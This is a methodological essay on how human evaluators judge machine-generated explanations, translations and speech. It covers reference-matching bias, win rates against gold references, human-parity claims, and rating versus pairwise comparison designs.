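The better prompt also told the models to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This would be a bad rule for explanations. The ECQA reference for the job item mentions an interview, so an explanation that employers fill vacancies from the applicants would count as extraneous, though it is correct and arguably better. It is safer to tell evaluators to look for contradictions with the reference and to accept sound reasons that it omits. Evaluators can also give a first verdict before they see the reference, so that researchers can measure how often it changes the verdict. If the reference contains an error, every evaluator may repeat it, and researchers could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

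### What a label does to the scores

Speech researchers have measured the effect of labeling a reference. In a MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) test, listeners hear a human recording marked as the reference. They then rate unmarked versions of the same sentence from 0 to 100: the systems' outputs, a copy of the human recording, and an "anchor", usually a deliberately degraded recording. Engineers developed the test for audio compression, where any audible difference from the original is damage. But a synthetic voice that stresses a different word than the human speaker may sound just as good.

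In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) gave the standard MUSHRA test to 113 Hindi listeners and 100 Tamil listeners, using three speech systems and 100 sentences per language. Another 102 Hindi and 97 Tamil listeners took a version without the marked reference recording, but an unmarked copy of it remained among the items they rated.

| Mean score | Hindi, marked | Hindi, not marked | Tamil, marked | Tamil, not marked |
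|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 78.7 |
| Best system | 67.7 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| Gap | 16.5 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 2.1 |

The researchers call this reference-matching bias, meaning that listeners penalize systems for differing from the marked recording, even if they sound as good. The Tamil scores fit this, since the best system gained 5.3 points when the marked recording was removed, but the human recording also lost 6.5 points. In Hindi, the human recording lost 7.8 points while the best system gained only 1.1, so most of the narrowing of the gap between them came from the human recording's lower score. Listeners who have just heard the marked version can recognize its copy and give it a high score.

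Another weakness of the Hindi result is that a different group of listeners may have narrowed the gap as much as removing the label did. In a further Hindi test, the researchers added two more recordings to the standard version and say they kept the marked reference. The human recording again averaged 76.4, only 7.4 points above the same system.

Blind comparisons give better evidence of bias. Fifteen listeners in each language compared each system with the human recording without knowing which was which. In Tamil, they preferred the best system in 54% of comparisons and the human recording in 41%. In the marked test, the same system had scored 13.8 points below the human recording.

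In a survey afterwards, 55% of 89 participants said they chose one of two systems as better because it was closer to the reference. But the questionnaire offered them that reason, and the test's instructions had told them to listen to the reference to understand high quality. A label often comes with instructions like these, and the study can't separate the effect of the label from that of the instructions.

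A common quality check can make the bias worse. The MUSHRA standard excludes listeners who score the unmarked copy of the reference below 90 on more than 15% of sentences. When Varadhan and colleagues raised the cut-off in steps, the human recording's average rose and the systems' averages fell, though the systems' ranking stayed the same. An attention check that requires evaluators to prefer the gold reference creates the same problem for text, because it removes careful evaluators who think the reference is poor.

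The bias could be larger for explanations than for speech. Recordings of a sentence all contain the same words and differ only in delivery, while two explanations can give different reasons, so an evaluator who matches them to the reference has more to penalize. But readers can easily see that a reference such as "health complications" is nonsense, and may then ignore it. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments with translations, in which the ranking of the systems changed with the choice of reference. Evaluators who saw poor references also showed more bias and agreed less. So the bias occurs with text too, but the MUSHRA figures can't predict its size for explanations. Researchers who need a labeled reference can measure the effect by hiding the label from half of the evaluators.

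### What a win is worth

A hidden reference avoids this bias, but beating it shows little if the reference is poor. Any coherent sentence should beat the nonsensical explanations that Narang and colleagues found in CoS-E.

A simple model shows how far the reference matters. Suppose a share $a$ of the system's explanations and a share $g$ of the references are acceptable, and that the two are independent. Evaluators always prefer an acceptable text to an unacceptable one, and choose at random if both are acceptable or neither is. The system's expected win rate is then

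$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - g}{2}$$

A system with 30% acceptable explanations wins 60% of comparisons when 10% of the references are acceptable. A system with 95% acceptable explanations has the same win rate when 75% of the references are acceptable. The second system might be ready for use, but the first is clearly not.

The model is crude. Using acceptance rates from Wiegreffe and colleagues, it predicts an 85% win rate for GPT-3 against CoS-E, close to the actual 86% with ties split, but it is off by 9 points for ECQA and 13 for e-SNLI. Evaluators also prefer some acceptable texts to others, and these preferences can outweigh a difference in acceptability.

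### Checking the references

The most useful check is to have the same evaluators rate the references and the system's explanations in the same task, without labels showing which is which. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does something similar in its yearly contest, where experts mark errors in the human translation as though it came from another system. Kim and colleagues collected the results for nine language pairs from 2022 to 2024 and found that between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error.

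Researchers also need ratings of the systems, collected in the same way, because those error rates alone don't show how the references compare with the systems. In 2023, the Chinese–English reference had errors in 87% of its passages and ranked 12th of 16. In 2022, the English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% and ranked first of 13, although having three annotations per passage may have turned up more errors.

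People should rate the references, because language models can badly misjudge good ones. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), two models scored the human references. They gave the English–Icelandic reference one of the two lowest averages among 13 language pairs, and their scores for it differed by 15 points. Human evaluators ranked the same reference alone in first place, about 20 points above the best system.

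If researchers find poor references before the comparison starts, they can commission new ones. If they find them later, they should report the win rate separately for items with acceptable references. Dropping the other items without saying so would change the sample, perhaps by removing the questions that are hardest to explain.

A second check is to collect references from several writers. In 2024, two professional translations of the same English texts into German ranked sixth and ninth of 19, so a system ranked between them would have beaten one human reference and lost to the other. Explanations give writers more freedom than translations do, so they probably differ more. With at least two references per item, each by a different person, researchers can report a win rate against each writer. They can also compare the writers with each other to see whether the system differs from them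 more than they differ among themselves.

People and models often write explanations of different lengths. In one half of the benchmark by Son and colleagues, the human explanations averaged 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-4o's averaged 45. Researchers can reduce this difference by giving the writers and the model the same length range and format. Shortening finished explanations is riskier because it may remove the reason an explanation gives.

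If the lengths still differ, researchers can analyze the results by length. Suppose a system wins 140 of 200 comparisons, or 70%. In 160 of them its explanation is much longer than the reference, and it wins 120. In the other 40 the lengths are similar, and it wins 20. The 70% then comes entirely from the pairs in which it wrote more. With enough data, a regression can use all the pairs:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1 - P(\text{win})} = d + \beta \log\frac{L_s}{L_r}$$

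Here $L_s$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the system's explanation and the reference. When they are equal, the last term is zero, so $d$ measures the system's advantage at equal length. This isn't necessarily fairer than the raw win rate. An explanation may be longer because it gives a reason that the reference lacks, and the adjustment would then remove part of a real advantage, so researchers should report both figures.

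Finally, readers need to know who wrote the references and how. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank systems and human translations in 21 language pairs. Translations that people made by editing machine output had an average rank of 1.3, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. Only two language pairs had both kinds, and in each the edited translation ranked first and the other 15th. The model may simply prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the original, and no human ratings were available to test this. Both kinds are called "human translation", but results against one may not hold against the other.

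A description of the references might read:

Four secondary-school teachers each wrote 125 explanations, so each of the 250 items has two by different writers. They saw the question, the correct answer and the other choices. We asked for 20 to 40 words that would help an adult who doesn't see why the answer is right. The teachers worked without language models, had no time limit and earned $30 an hour. We corrected only spelling. Three evaluators rated every reference in the same task as the systems' explanations, and at least two of them accepted 89% of the references.

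### Comparing two systems through the reference

Researchers who have compared two systems with the same references often want to know which of the two is better. Suppose that A beats the reference in 80% of cases and B in 70%, with no ties. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are A's odds against the reference divided by B's:

$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.7/0.3} = \frac{4}{2.33} \approx 1.71$$

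Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.71/2.71, so the model predicts that A beats B in about 63% of cases. Thurstone's normal curve gives 62%.

This prediction assumes that both sets of judgments used the same items, references, question and rule for ties, and that the evaluators had similar tastes. It also assumes that a single kind of quality decides every comparison. If A beats the references because its grammar is better, and B because it gives more facts, then an evaluator comparing A with B has to choose between better grammar and more facts, which no evaluator has yet done.

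The win rates against the reference also don't determine which system is better on each item. Suppose there are 100 items, and evaluators never contradict themselves. A and B both beat the reference on 70 items, A alone beats it on another 10, and both lose on the remaining 20. A must beat B on the 10 items where only A beat the reference. On the other 90, either system could be better, so A's win rate against B could be anything from 10% to 100%. The model's estimate of 63% depends on the assumption that the system with the higher win rate is also better on those 90 items by a predictable amount.

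Even when the assumptions hold, indirect comparison is imprecise. With 250 independent judgments for each system, the 95% interval around the predicted 63% runs from about 53% to 72%. A direct comparison would give an interval from 57% to 69% with only 250 judgments in total. A weak reference makes the indirect estimate even less precise. If A wins 98% of its 250 comparisons with the reference and B wins 96%, a difference of five judgments, the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, with an interval from 41% to 86%.

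Varadhan and colleagues compared two of their Tamil systems, VITS and FastSpeech 2, with a human recording and with each other. On a scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores favor the recording, VITS averaged −0.57 and FastSpeech 2 averaged −0.60, which puts VITS slightly ahead. Yet FastSpeech 2 beat the recording slightly more often, in 33.5% of comparisons versus 31.5% for VITS. When listeners compared the two systems directly, they favored FastSpeech 2 by 0.13 points. The researchers reasonably concluded that the systems perform similarly, but the scores against the recording could not have ranked them.

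Comparing systems indirectly, by their win rates against the gold reference, is enough to drop the weakest of a dozen. Comparing systems A and B directly is necessary when the study's main claim is that A explains better than B, or when their win rates are close together, near 100%, or from different studies.

### Claims of human parity

When a system scores as well as the references, researchers may be tempted to claim that it has reached human parity. The best-known dispute over such a claim began in 2018 with *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences, and their scores showed no significant difference between the system and professional translators. The system scored significantly higher than crowdsourced translations by non-professionals, so the result depended on whose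 translations it was compared with.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied in the same year with *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. They asked professional translators to compare the system's output with the professional translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. When judging how well the meaning was kept, the translators had no significant preference for either version of single sentences, but they preferred the human version of whole documents. They preferred the human version for fluency in both cases. Some faults, such as giving the same person two different names, only appear across sentences.

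The first study therefore missed a difference that better-qualified evaluators found with more context. Evaluators of explanations may likewise fail to notice that a fluent reason is wrong if they don't know the subject or can't see the rival answers. A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of parity unless the study could have detected a difference that matters.

Later WMT contests addressed most of these objections, but the human references still did worse against machine translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human references were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs. In the 2025 contest, where professional annotators saw each translation in the context of the whole document, the human references reached the winning group for only 6 of 15 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a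 Google model, reached it for 14 of the 15.

The results varied widely by language. The Icelandic and Japanese references each ranked first alone, while the Serbian one was in the fourth group. Different agencies translated different language pairs, so quality may vary, as Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge. They also deliberately chose difficult texts, which are hard for human translators too. Beating the Serbian reference therefore shows only that a system did better than one agency did on those texts. A better translator might have produced a Serbian reference that ranked as high as the Icelandic one.

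For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to give translators new instructions, encourage them to edit machine output, and omit human references for many language pairs. In the related task on automatic evaluation, WMT describes the available references as machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. These references may be better translations, but a tie with one of them is no longer evidence of how a system compares with people working unaided. A system may also gain an advantage if the editors started from its output.

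### From joke explanations to edited references

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel et al., 2023) tests whether models understand captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. Evaluators preferred human explanations of the jokes to GPT-4's in more than two thirds of comparisons, even though GPT-4 had received a written description of each cartoon.

Crowd workers had not produced good enough explanations, so one of the researchers wrote the references. This made them much harder to beat than those in CoS-E. It also means GPT-4's explanations lost to those of one motivated expert with a particular idea of what explaining a joke involves. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result no longer describes what models can do, but it shows how much the choice of writer can matter.

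The benchmark by Son and colleagues sets a similar task, but with surprising outcomes instead of jokes. Twenty-six graduate students in computer science and AI wrote explanations for 299 of its 1,015 images. GPT-4o rated the specificity of these explanations at 2.29 out of 5 on average, and its own at 3.46. The researchers then had GPT-4o revise the students' explanations, which raised their average to 3.63, and used the revised versions as the references.

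GPT-4o helped write the references, judged them better than the originals, and judged most of the comparisons with other models. The researchers left GPT-4o out of the main contest because models tend to favor their own output, but the same preference could help the references it had revised. The revision also made the students' explanations longer.

Human evaluators judged a small part of the results. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that received five relevant worked examples with each item, won 32% of 50 comparisons on the odd-looking images and 56% of 50 on the ordinary ones. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, its win rates on larger samples were 61.8% and 65.5%. The 95% interval for the 56% result (28 wins) runs from 42% to 70%, so Phi-4 may have been better or worse than the references. The paper is unclear about what Phi-4 was compared with. In the main text it is the revised human explanations,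 but in an appendix example it is another version of the same system.

If the opponents were the revised texts, the human win rates measure how Phi-4 compares with student work that GPT-4o has rewritten. Comparing Phi-4 with the students themselves would require their original texts as a second opponent, which would take 50 more comparisons for each half of the benchmark.

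## What happens when the same texts are judged both ways

GPT-3's explanations tied with those in ECQA when evaluators compared them, but scored clearly higher when evaluators rated them separately. One study can't establish how common such mismatches are or what causes them. Other researchers have run both designs on the same forecasts, translations, chatbot responses and paintings, and in one case on explanations. In these studies, the two designs usually give the same result for which system is better, but often give different results for which of two particular texts is better.

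### Telling systems apart

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments. In each pair, one group of evaluators rated texts one at a time and another compared them two at a time. The texts were weather forecasts, short image descriptions, and Wikipedia introductions in which programs had chosen how to refer to people (for instance, by full name or pronoun). Evaluators compared two texts by moving a slider toward the better one, and farther if their preference was stronger.

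The table gives the number of judgments, the number of pairs of sources whose scores differed significantly, and the agreement between evaluators, measured by Kendall's W.

| Texts and attribute | Judgments, rating / comparison | Pairs told apart, rating | Pairs told apart, comparison | Agreement, rating / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 / 300 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
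| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 / 300 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Weather, clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
| Weather, readability | 484 / 1,210 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Images, adequacy | 896 / 3,136 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| Images, fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

Comparison distinguished more pairs of sources than rating did in five of the six tests. But only the Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, and there comparison distinguished more pairs on clarity and fewer on fluency. In the other experiments, evaluators made 2.5 to 3.5 times as many comparisons as ratings. Each comparison also involves two texts, so every source of image descriptions appeared in 784 comparisons but received only 112 ratings. With that much extra data, either design would detect more differences.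 Belz and Kow's reported degrees of freedom for the image descriptions also imply that they counted each comparison twice, once for each source, which makes the sample look larger than it was.

The clarity result for Wikipedia is therefore the best evidence in this study in favor of comparison. Evaluators also repeated their own judgments more consistently when comparing (0.69) than when rating (0.53). However, the comparison screen helped evaluators see at once what to compare, because it highlighted references to people in yellow if both texts used the same words and in orange if they differed. The raters saw one text with all its references in yellow.

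Belz and Kow suggest that comparison did worse on fluency partly because every system was compared only with the original human-written text. But this was also true for clarity, where comparison did better, so it can't be the whole explanation.

They also count it as an advantage that differences between evaluators had less effect on the comparison scores. For the forecasts and image descriptions, the design nearly guarantees this, since a strict evaluator can't lower both texts' scores at once. When one of the two texts was always the human one, evaluators could differ in how much they favored it, and for fluency they differed significantly.

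### Marking errors alone and side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a more closely matched test in machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, the same professional translators judged the same texts in three ways. In the first, they marked the type and severity of each error in a single translation, and the researchers calculated a score from these marks. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only rated which of two translations was better, on a five-point scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Three translators judged every text, and the researchers picked ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five for Chinese to English and five for English to German.

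The plain choices showed a significant difference (at the 5% level) in eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for each of the error-marking designs. Song and colleagues describe plain choices as less sensitive to subtle differences, because they produced more ties, but these counts don't support that.

Agreement between translators improved less than one might expect. These are the alphas for which of the two translations was better:

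| Languages | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When translators chose between two texts instead of marking errors in one text at a time, alpha rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. It rose most when they saw both texts and also had to mark specific errors. Song and colleagues think marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy against style in one step. Evaluators of explanations face the same problem when one explanation is better written and the other gives a better reason.

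Translators also marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations side by side. When two systems made the same error, a translator should have marked it in both translations. Translators who saw one text at a time marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. With the texts side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. Averaged over stricter and looser definitions of what counts as the same error, the gain was about 38 percentage points.

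Part of this gain may not come from comparison. Consistency also rose by about 19.5 points for systems that the translators never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing texts sharpened the translators' general standards. But the translators marked single texts in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so they may have just become more experienced. If so, only about half of the 38 points came from seeing both texts together.

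### Verdicts on the same pair

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether ratings and choices agreed on the better response in each of 500 pairs generated by Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better response in a pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each response or pair. In the rating design, they counted the response with the higher score as the winner.

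| Outcome | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both designs | 27.3% |
| Tie in both designs | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the choices | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the choices | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two designs agreed on 40.6% of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues stress that the designs disagreed on nearly 60%, but in most of those cases (45% of all pairs), only one design produced a tie. The designs favored opposite texts in only about 14% of all pairs.

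The number of ties may depend partly on how the researchers combined the scores. In a related analysis, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, responses with averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would count as tied at 5, although workers rated the second higher on average. This would help explain why the ratings produced more ties than the pairwise choices (41% against 31%).

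The 40.6% also needs a benchmark, because people disagree even when the design stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choice with the combined choice of the other three, giving half a point if exactly one of the two verdicts was "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1%. By this measure, switching from ratings to choices changed the verdicts about as much as switching to another evaluator.

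This doesn't prove that the two designs measure the same thing. Combining three people's judgments removes some noise, so two combined verdicts should agree more often than a combined verdict and a single person's. They didn't, so the design itself may have a real effect. Under the half-point rule, two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of wins and ties would score about 56%, so neither figure indicates much agreement.

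Noise alone can produce many reversals. In the pairs where both designs had a winner, the winners were opposite 34% of the time. Suppose both designs measure the same quality, and each identifies the better response 78% of the time, with independent errors. They would then agree $0.78^2 + 0.22^2 = 66\%$ of the time, when both are right or both are wrong, and have opposite winners the other 34%. Bansal and colleagues found that the reversed pairs had closer ratings than the pairs with the same winner, as one would expect from noise.

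Song and colleagues found similar disagreement when professionals judged the same texts under every design. Marking errors in one translation at a time and choosing between two side by side gave the same verdict, including ties, on 57% of Chinese–English passages and 54% of English–German ones. The two side-by-side designs agreed on 63% of passages in both language pairs. A researcher trying to identify which explanations a system got wrong should therefore expect the answer to depend on the design, and probably on the evaluators too.

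### Which system looks better

Song and colleagues' results suggest that disagreements on single items usually cancel out over many items, so they matter less for comparing systems. All three designs ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. In the tenth pair, the two error-marking designs favored one system and the plain choices favored the other, but the difference in the choices was not significant.

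One of the nine pairs compared GPT-4 with a human reference translation. Translators favored the human translation in every design, but by different margins. The difference was significant when they marked errors in one translation at a time and when they simply chose the better translation. It was small and not significant when they marked errors in both translations side by side ($p = 0.41$). A researcher who used only the side-by-side design could easily have reported that GPT-4 was as good as the human translator.

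Bansal and colleagues found a case in which the evaluation design did affect which system looked better. They made two improved versions of Alpaca, each of which generates 64 responses to a request and returns the one that a second model scores highest. One scoring model was trained on GPT-3.5's ratings of responses, and the other on its choices between pairs of responses. Crowd workers then judged both versions' responses to 553 new requests against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

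When the workers made choices, the version trained on choices exceeded the original Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the version trained on ratings exceeded it by 5.3. When the workers gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. So each version gained more than the other under the design that had supplied its training data.

The second result, however, is nearly a tie. The lead in the ratings was only 0.7 points, and with 553 requests, chance alone can easily move a win rate by two points. The change between designs, from a 5.9-point lead for one version to a 0.7-point lead for the other, is more interesting, but its standard error is roughly up to 4 points, so chance could explain it too. GPT-3.5 produced the same pattern as the evaluator, which gives the finding some support, but it had also supplied the training data.

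In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) had 130 people judge videos of an animated speaker whose gestures came from three models. Each person rated some of the videos and compared those same videos in pairs. Half rated first, and half compared first. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the two methods would produce different rankings, but the rankings correlated significantly.

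In *Learning to Explain*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2019) ran the test closest to the subject of explanations. They trained models to complete sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because". In one survey, 75 people ranked seven to nine completions of each sentence, including the original human one. In another, 60 people rated either the human completions or those of one leading model from 0 to 1.

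The human text came first in both surveys. In the rankings, where 0 is the top place and 1 the bottom, its average was between 0.24 and 0.27 on the three sets of sentences. The model later used in the ratings averaged between 0.41 and 0.45. The ratings add the details:

| Attribute | Human completions | Model's completions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goodness | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.54 |
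| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Grammar | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Only the ratings showed that the model wrote more grammatically than people did and that its texts were in the middle of the scale overall. GPT-3 later wrote more grammatically than people too. Nie and colleagues describe their model's texts as more good than bad, but the 95% interval for overall goodness runs from 0.45 to 0.55, so the texts could equally have been slightly more bad than good.

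The rankings show only relative position, so a model can rank higher if it is compared with weak ones. One of the models was trained on film subtitles, answered the example above with "I don't know", and ranked far below the rest.

### What a steadier order costs

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting used both designs. Each of three categories of painting had 50 works and five experts, who judged five aspects such as composition, color and overall quality. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5, and could consult example paintings for each score level. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with a tie option.

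The experts agreed more closely on rankings derived from comparisons than on those derived from ratings. Kendall's W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. But some of the extra agreement must come from repetition, because an expert's ranking by comparison used about 24 judgments of each painting on each aspect, while the ranking by ratings used one.

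For a fairer check on individual pairs, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs and calculated alpha for both sets. Alpha was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.309 for ratings, so comparison still had a modest advantage. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42% of pairs when comparing directly and on 29% when the verdicts came from ratings. The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may have had some effect.

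The ratings took about 7 expert-hours in total and the comparisons about 108. With the same 108 hours, the researchers could have collected ratings from about 15 times as many experts. Their own figures suggest that this would have worked well. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's, and the ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.91. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, whereas three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half altogether. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each uses the full panel under its own design, and three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does.)

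The cost difference looks even larger in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues. They tested six methods on eight answers written by four language models to a question about a workplace's listening tests. The four quantitative methods were a five-point rating, a yes-or-no rating, pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling, each used by five people. All 20 participants also gave spoken and written feedback. Every quantitative method ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral-7B last, but the order of the two models in between varied.

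Popp and colleagues estimate that a study of eight texts would cost €69 with five-point ratings and €2,297 with pairwise comparisons. Little of this 33-fold difference comes from the time each participant needs. A participant took 61 minutes to compare all 28 pairs on ten criteria and 26 minutes to rate the eight texts on the same criteria, or about 13 seconds per choice and 20 seconds per rating.

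Most of the difference comes from how many people Popp and colleagues estimate each method needs: 13 for ratings and 187 for comparisons. They extrapolated these numbers from five people per method, and the section they cite for the calculation doesn't show it. In the usual formulas, the number of people depends on the square of the estimated effect, so a 14-fold difference in people can result from effects that differ by a factor of less than four. With five people in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The sample is therefore too small to estimate these costs. Popp and colleagues consider it sufficient for that, though they acknowledge that it is too small to compare the models.

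The participants' comments are more useful. Three of the five who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed because the same texts kept coming back. The raters mostly liked their five-point scale but complained about scrolling.

Studies that report shorter times for comparisons usually count the time per judgment. Wolfert and Kucherenko found comparisons slightly faster, with better agreement. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, in a small test where eight people judged image captions. These results are consistent with the high total times in the other two studies, which compared many items with one another. With only two systems, one comparison replaces two ratings.

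### Why the mean and the win rate can disagree

The two designs can also favor different systems when every evaluator is perfectly consistent. Suppose systems A and B each explain four items, and an evaluator's ratings reflect exactly how good each explanation seems:

| Item | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Mean | 3.25 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

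B has the higher mean, but A wins three of the four comparisons, because a win rate ignores how badly A lost the fourth.

Neither result is wrong. A developer who worries about bad explanations reaching the public should prefer B. If users will see explanations from both systems and pick one, A's win rate predicts their choices better. Researchers can check for this cause by converting the ratings into wins item by item. If the converted ratings agree with the choices, the disagreement came from how the scores were aggregated; otherwise, it has another cause.

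Bansal and colleagues' results fall into the second category. They converted the ratings into wins before comparing them with the choices, both for the 500 pairs and for the improved versions of Alpaca, so a few large differences can't explain the mismatch. Popp and colleagues' results show how much a system's consistency can matter. They picked one of the best and one of the worst answers from each model. Both of GPT-4's answers were middling. Other models' best answers generally beat them, but those models' worst answers were much worse. A study that used only each model's best answer would probably not have ranked GPT-4 first.

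### Attributes that matter only side by side

A psychological explanation is that people apply different standards when they see two things together. In 1996 Christopher Hsee proposed the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little influence when people see an option alone and more when they see two options together.

In Hsee's best-known example, one music dictionary has 10,000 entries and is like new, and another has 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only the intact dictionary were willing to pay more than people who saw only the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with 20,000 entries, because they could see that the other had only half as many.

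Bad grammar in an explanation is like the torn cover, since readers notice it without a second text. A missing step is more like the number of entries. For example, "Applying for a job can result in being employed" may look complete until the reader sees another explanation that mentions the interview. If the hypothesis holds for explanations, ratings should depend more on grammar and obvious errors, and comparisons more on how much of the reasoning each text includes. This would fit the result for ECQA, whose explanations were more informative than GPT-3's but less grammatical.

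Some other results also fit the hypothesis. In Belz and Kow's Wikipedia experiments, comparison helped with clarity but not fluency, which evaluators could judge well enough without it. Zhao and colleagues found that comparison improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for color. But agreement is only indirect evidence, because the hypothesis is about which option people prefer.

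Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their judgments. For one pair of responses, workers who compared the two preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the same responses singly marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. In their summary, however, Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which raters favor dense responses and people choosing between responses favor accurate ones. A few conflicting cases can't establish which attributes people weigh more heavily when comparing responses than when rating them singly.

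Bansal and colleagues also ran a third test to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of seeing a second response. Workers saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7, the same scale used for the single ratings. When the researchers converted these scores into winners and ties, the results disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This is almost the same as the 59% disagreement between single ratings and choices, so people's judgments may change because they see the other response, not because they choose instead of score. But a second round of single ratings might also have disagreed with the first on more than half of the pairs, and the researchers don't report such a repeat.

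None of these studies was designed to test Hsee's hypothesis. A direct test with explanations would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a good explanation and make two damaged versions, one with grammatical mistakes and one with a missing step. Some evaluators would rate one version alone, and others would compare the two. If the hypothesis is right, the version with the missing step will do better in the ratings than in the comparisons.

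### Scoring two texts on one screen

Some researchers try to get the advantages of both designs by presenting two outputs together and asking for a score for each as well as a preference. Shi, Tjandra and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAM Audio* to evaluate a Meta model that extracts one sound, such as a barking dog, from a recording. Evaluators heard the outputs of two systems, answered detailed questions about each, scored each from 1 to 5 and said which they preferred.

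Shi and colleagues report that scoring outputs side by side made the confidence intervals for the difference between systems up to 20% narrower than scoring them singly. They estimate that this reduces the sample size needed by roughly 30%, which is plausible because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size and $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Asking for a preference also improved agreement and increased the average difference between the two scores by about 0.15 points. But an item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a preference alone. They present these results as observations from several studies, without the underlying data.

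The larger score differences aren't necessarily more accurate, because evaluators who know they will have to state a preference may spread their scores apart to match it. Shi and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of when they asked for a preference. They recommend asking every time, because evaluators might otherwise avoid equal scores to escape an extra question, but in their instructions for evaluators the question appears only after equal scores. Asking every time seems safer for anyone who copies the method.

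The main drawback is anchoring. An output got lower scores when it appeared next to a better one. A system's explanations would therefore score lower beside an expert's carefully written reference, and probably higher beside an explanation from CoS-E. Because of this, Shi and colleagues rely mainly on win rates and score differences, and advise caution with the scores themselves. Their hybrid is more informative than a simple comparison, but a separate rating is still needed to find out how many explanations are good enough.

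Anchoring may be weaker when evaluators have to justify a score. In Song and colleagues' side-by-side error marking, the same GPT-4 translations appeared once with another system's output and once with the human reference. Their standardized scores were −0.29 and −0.31, close to the −0.27 they received when marked alone. This is only a mild test, because the researchers had chosen comparison translations of similar quality. A much better or worse translation alongside might have moved the score more.

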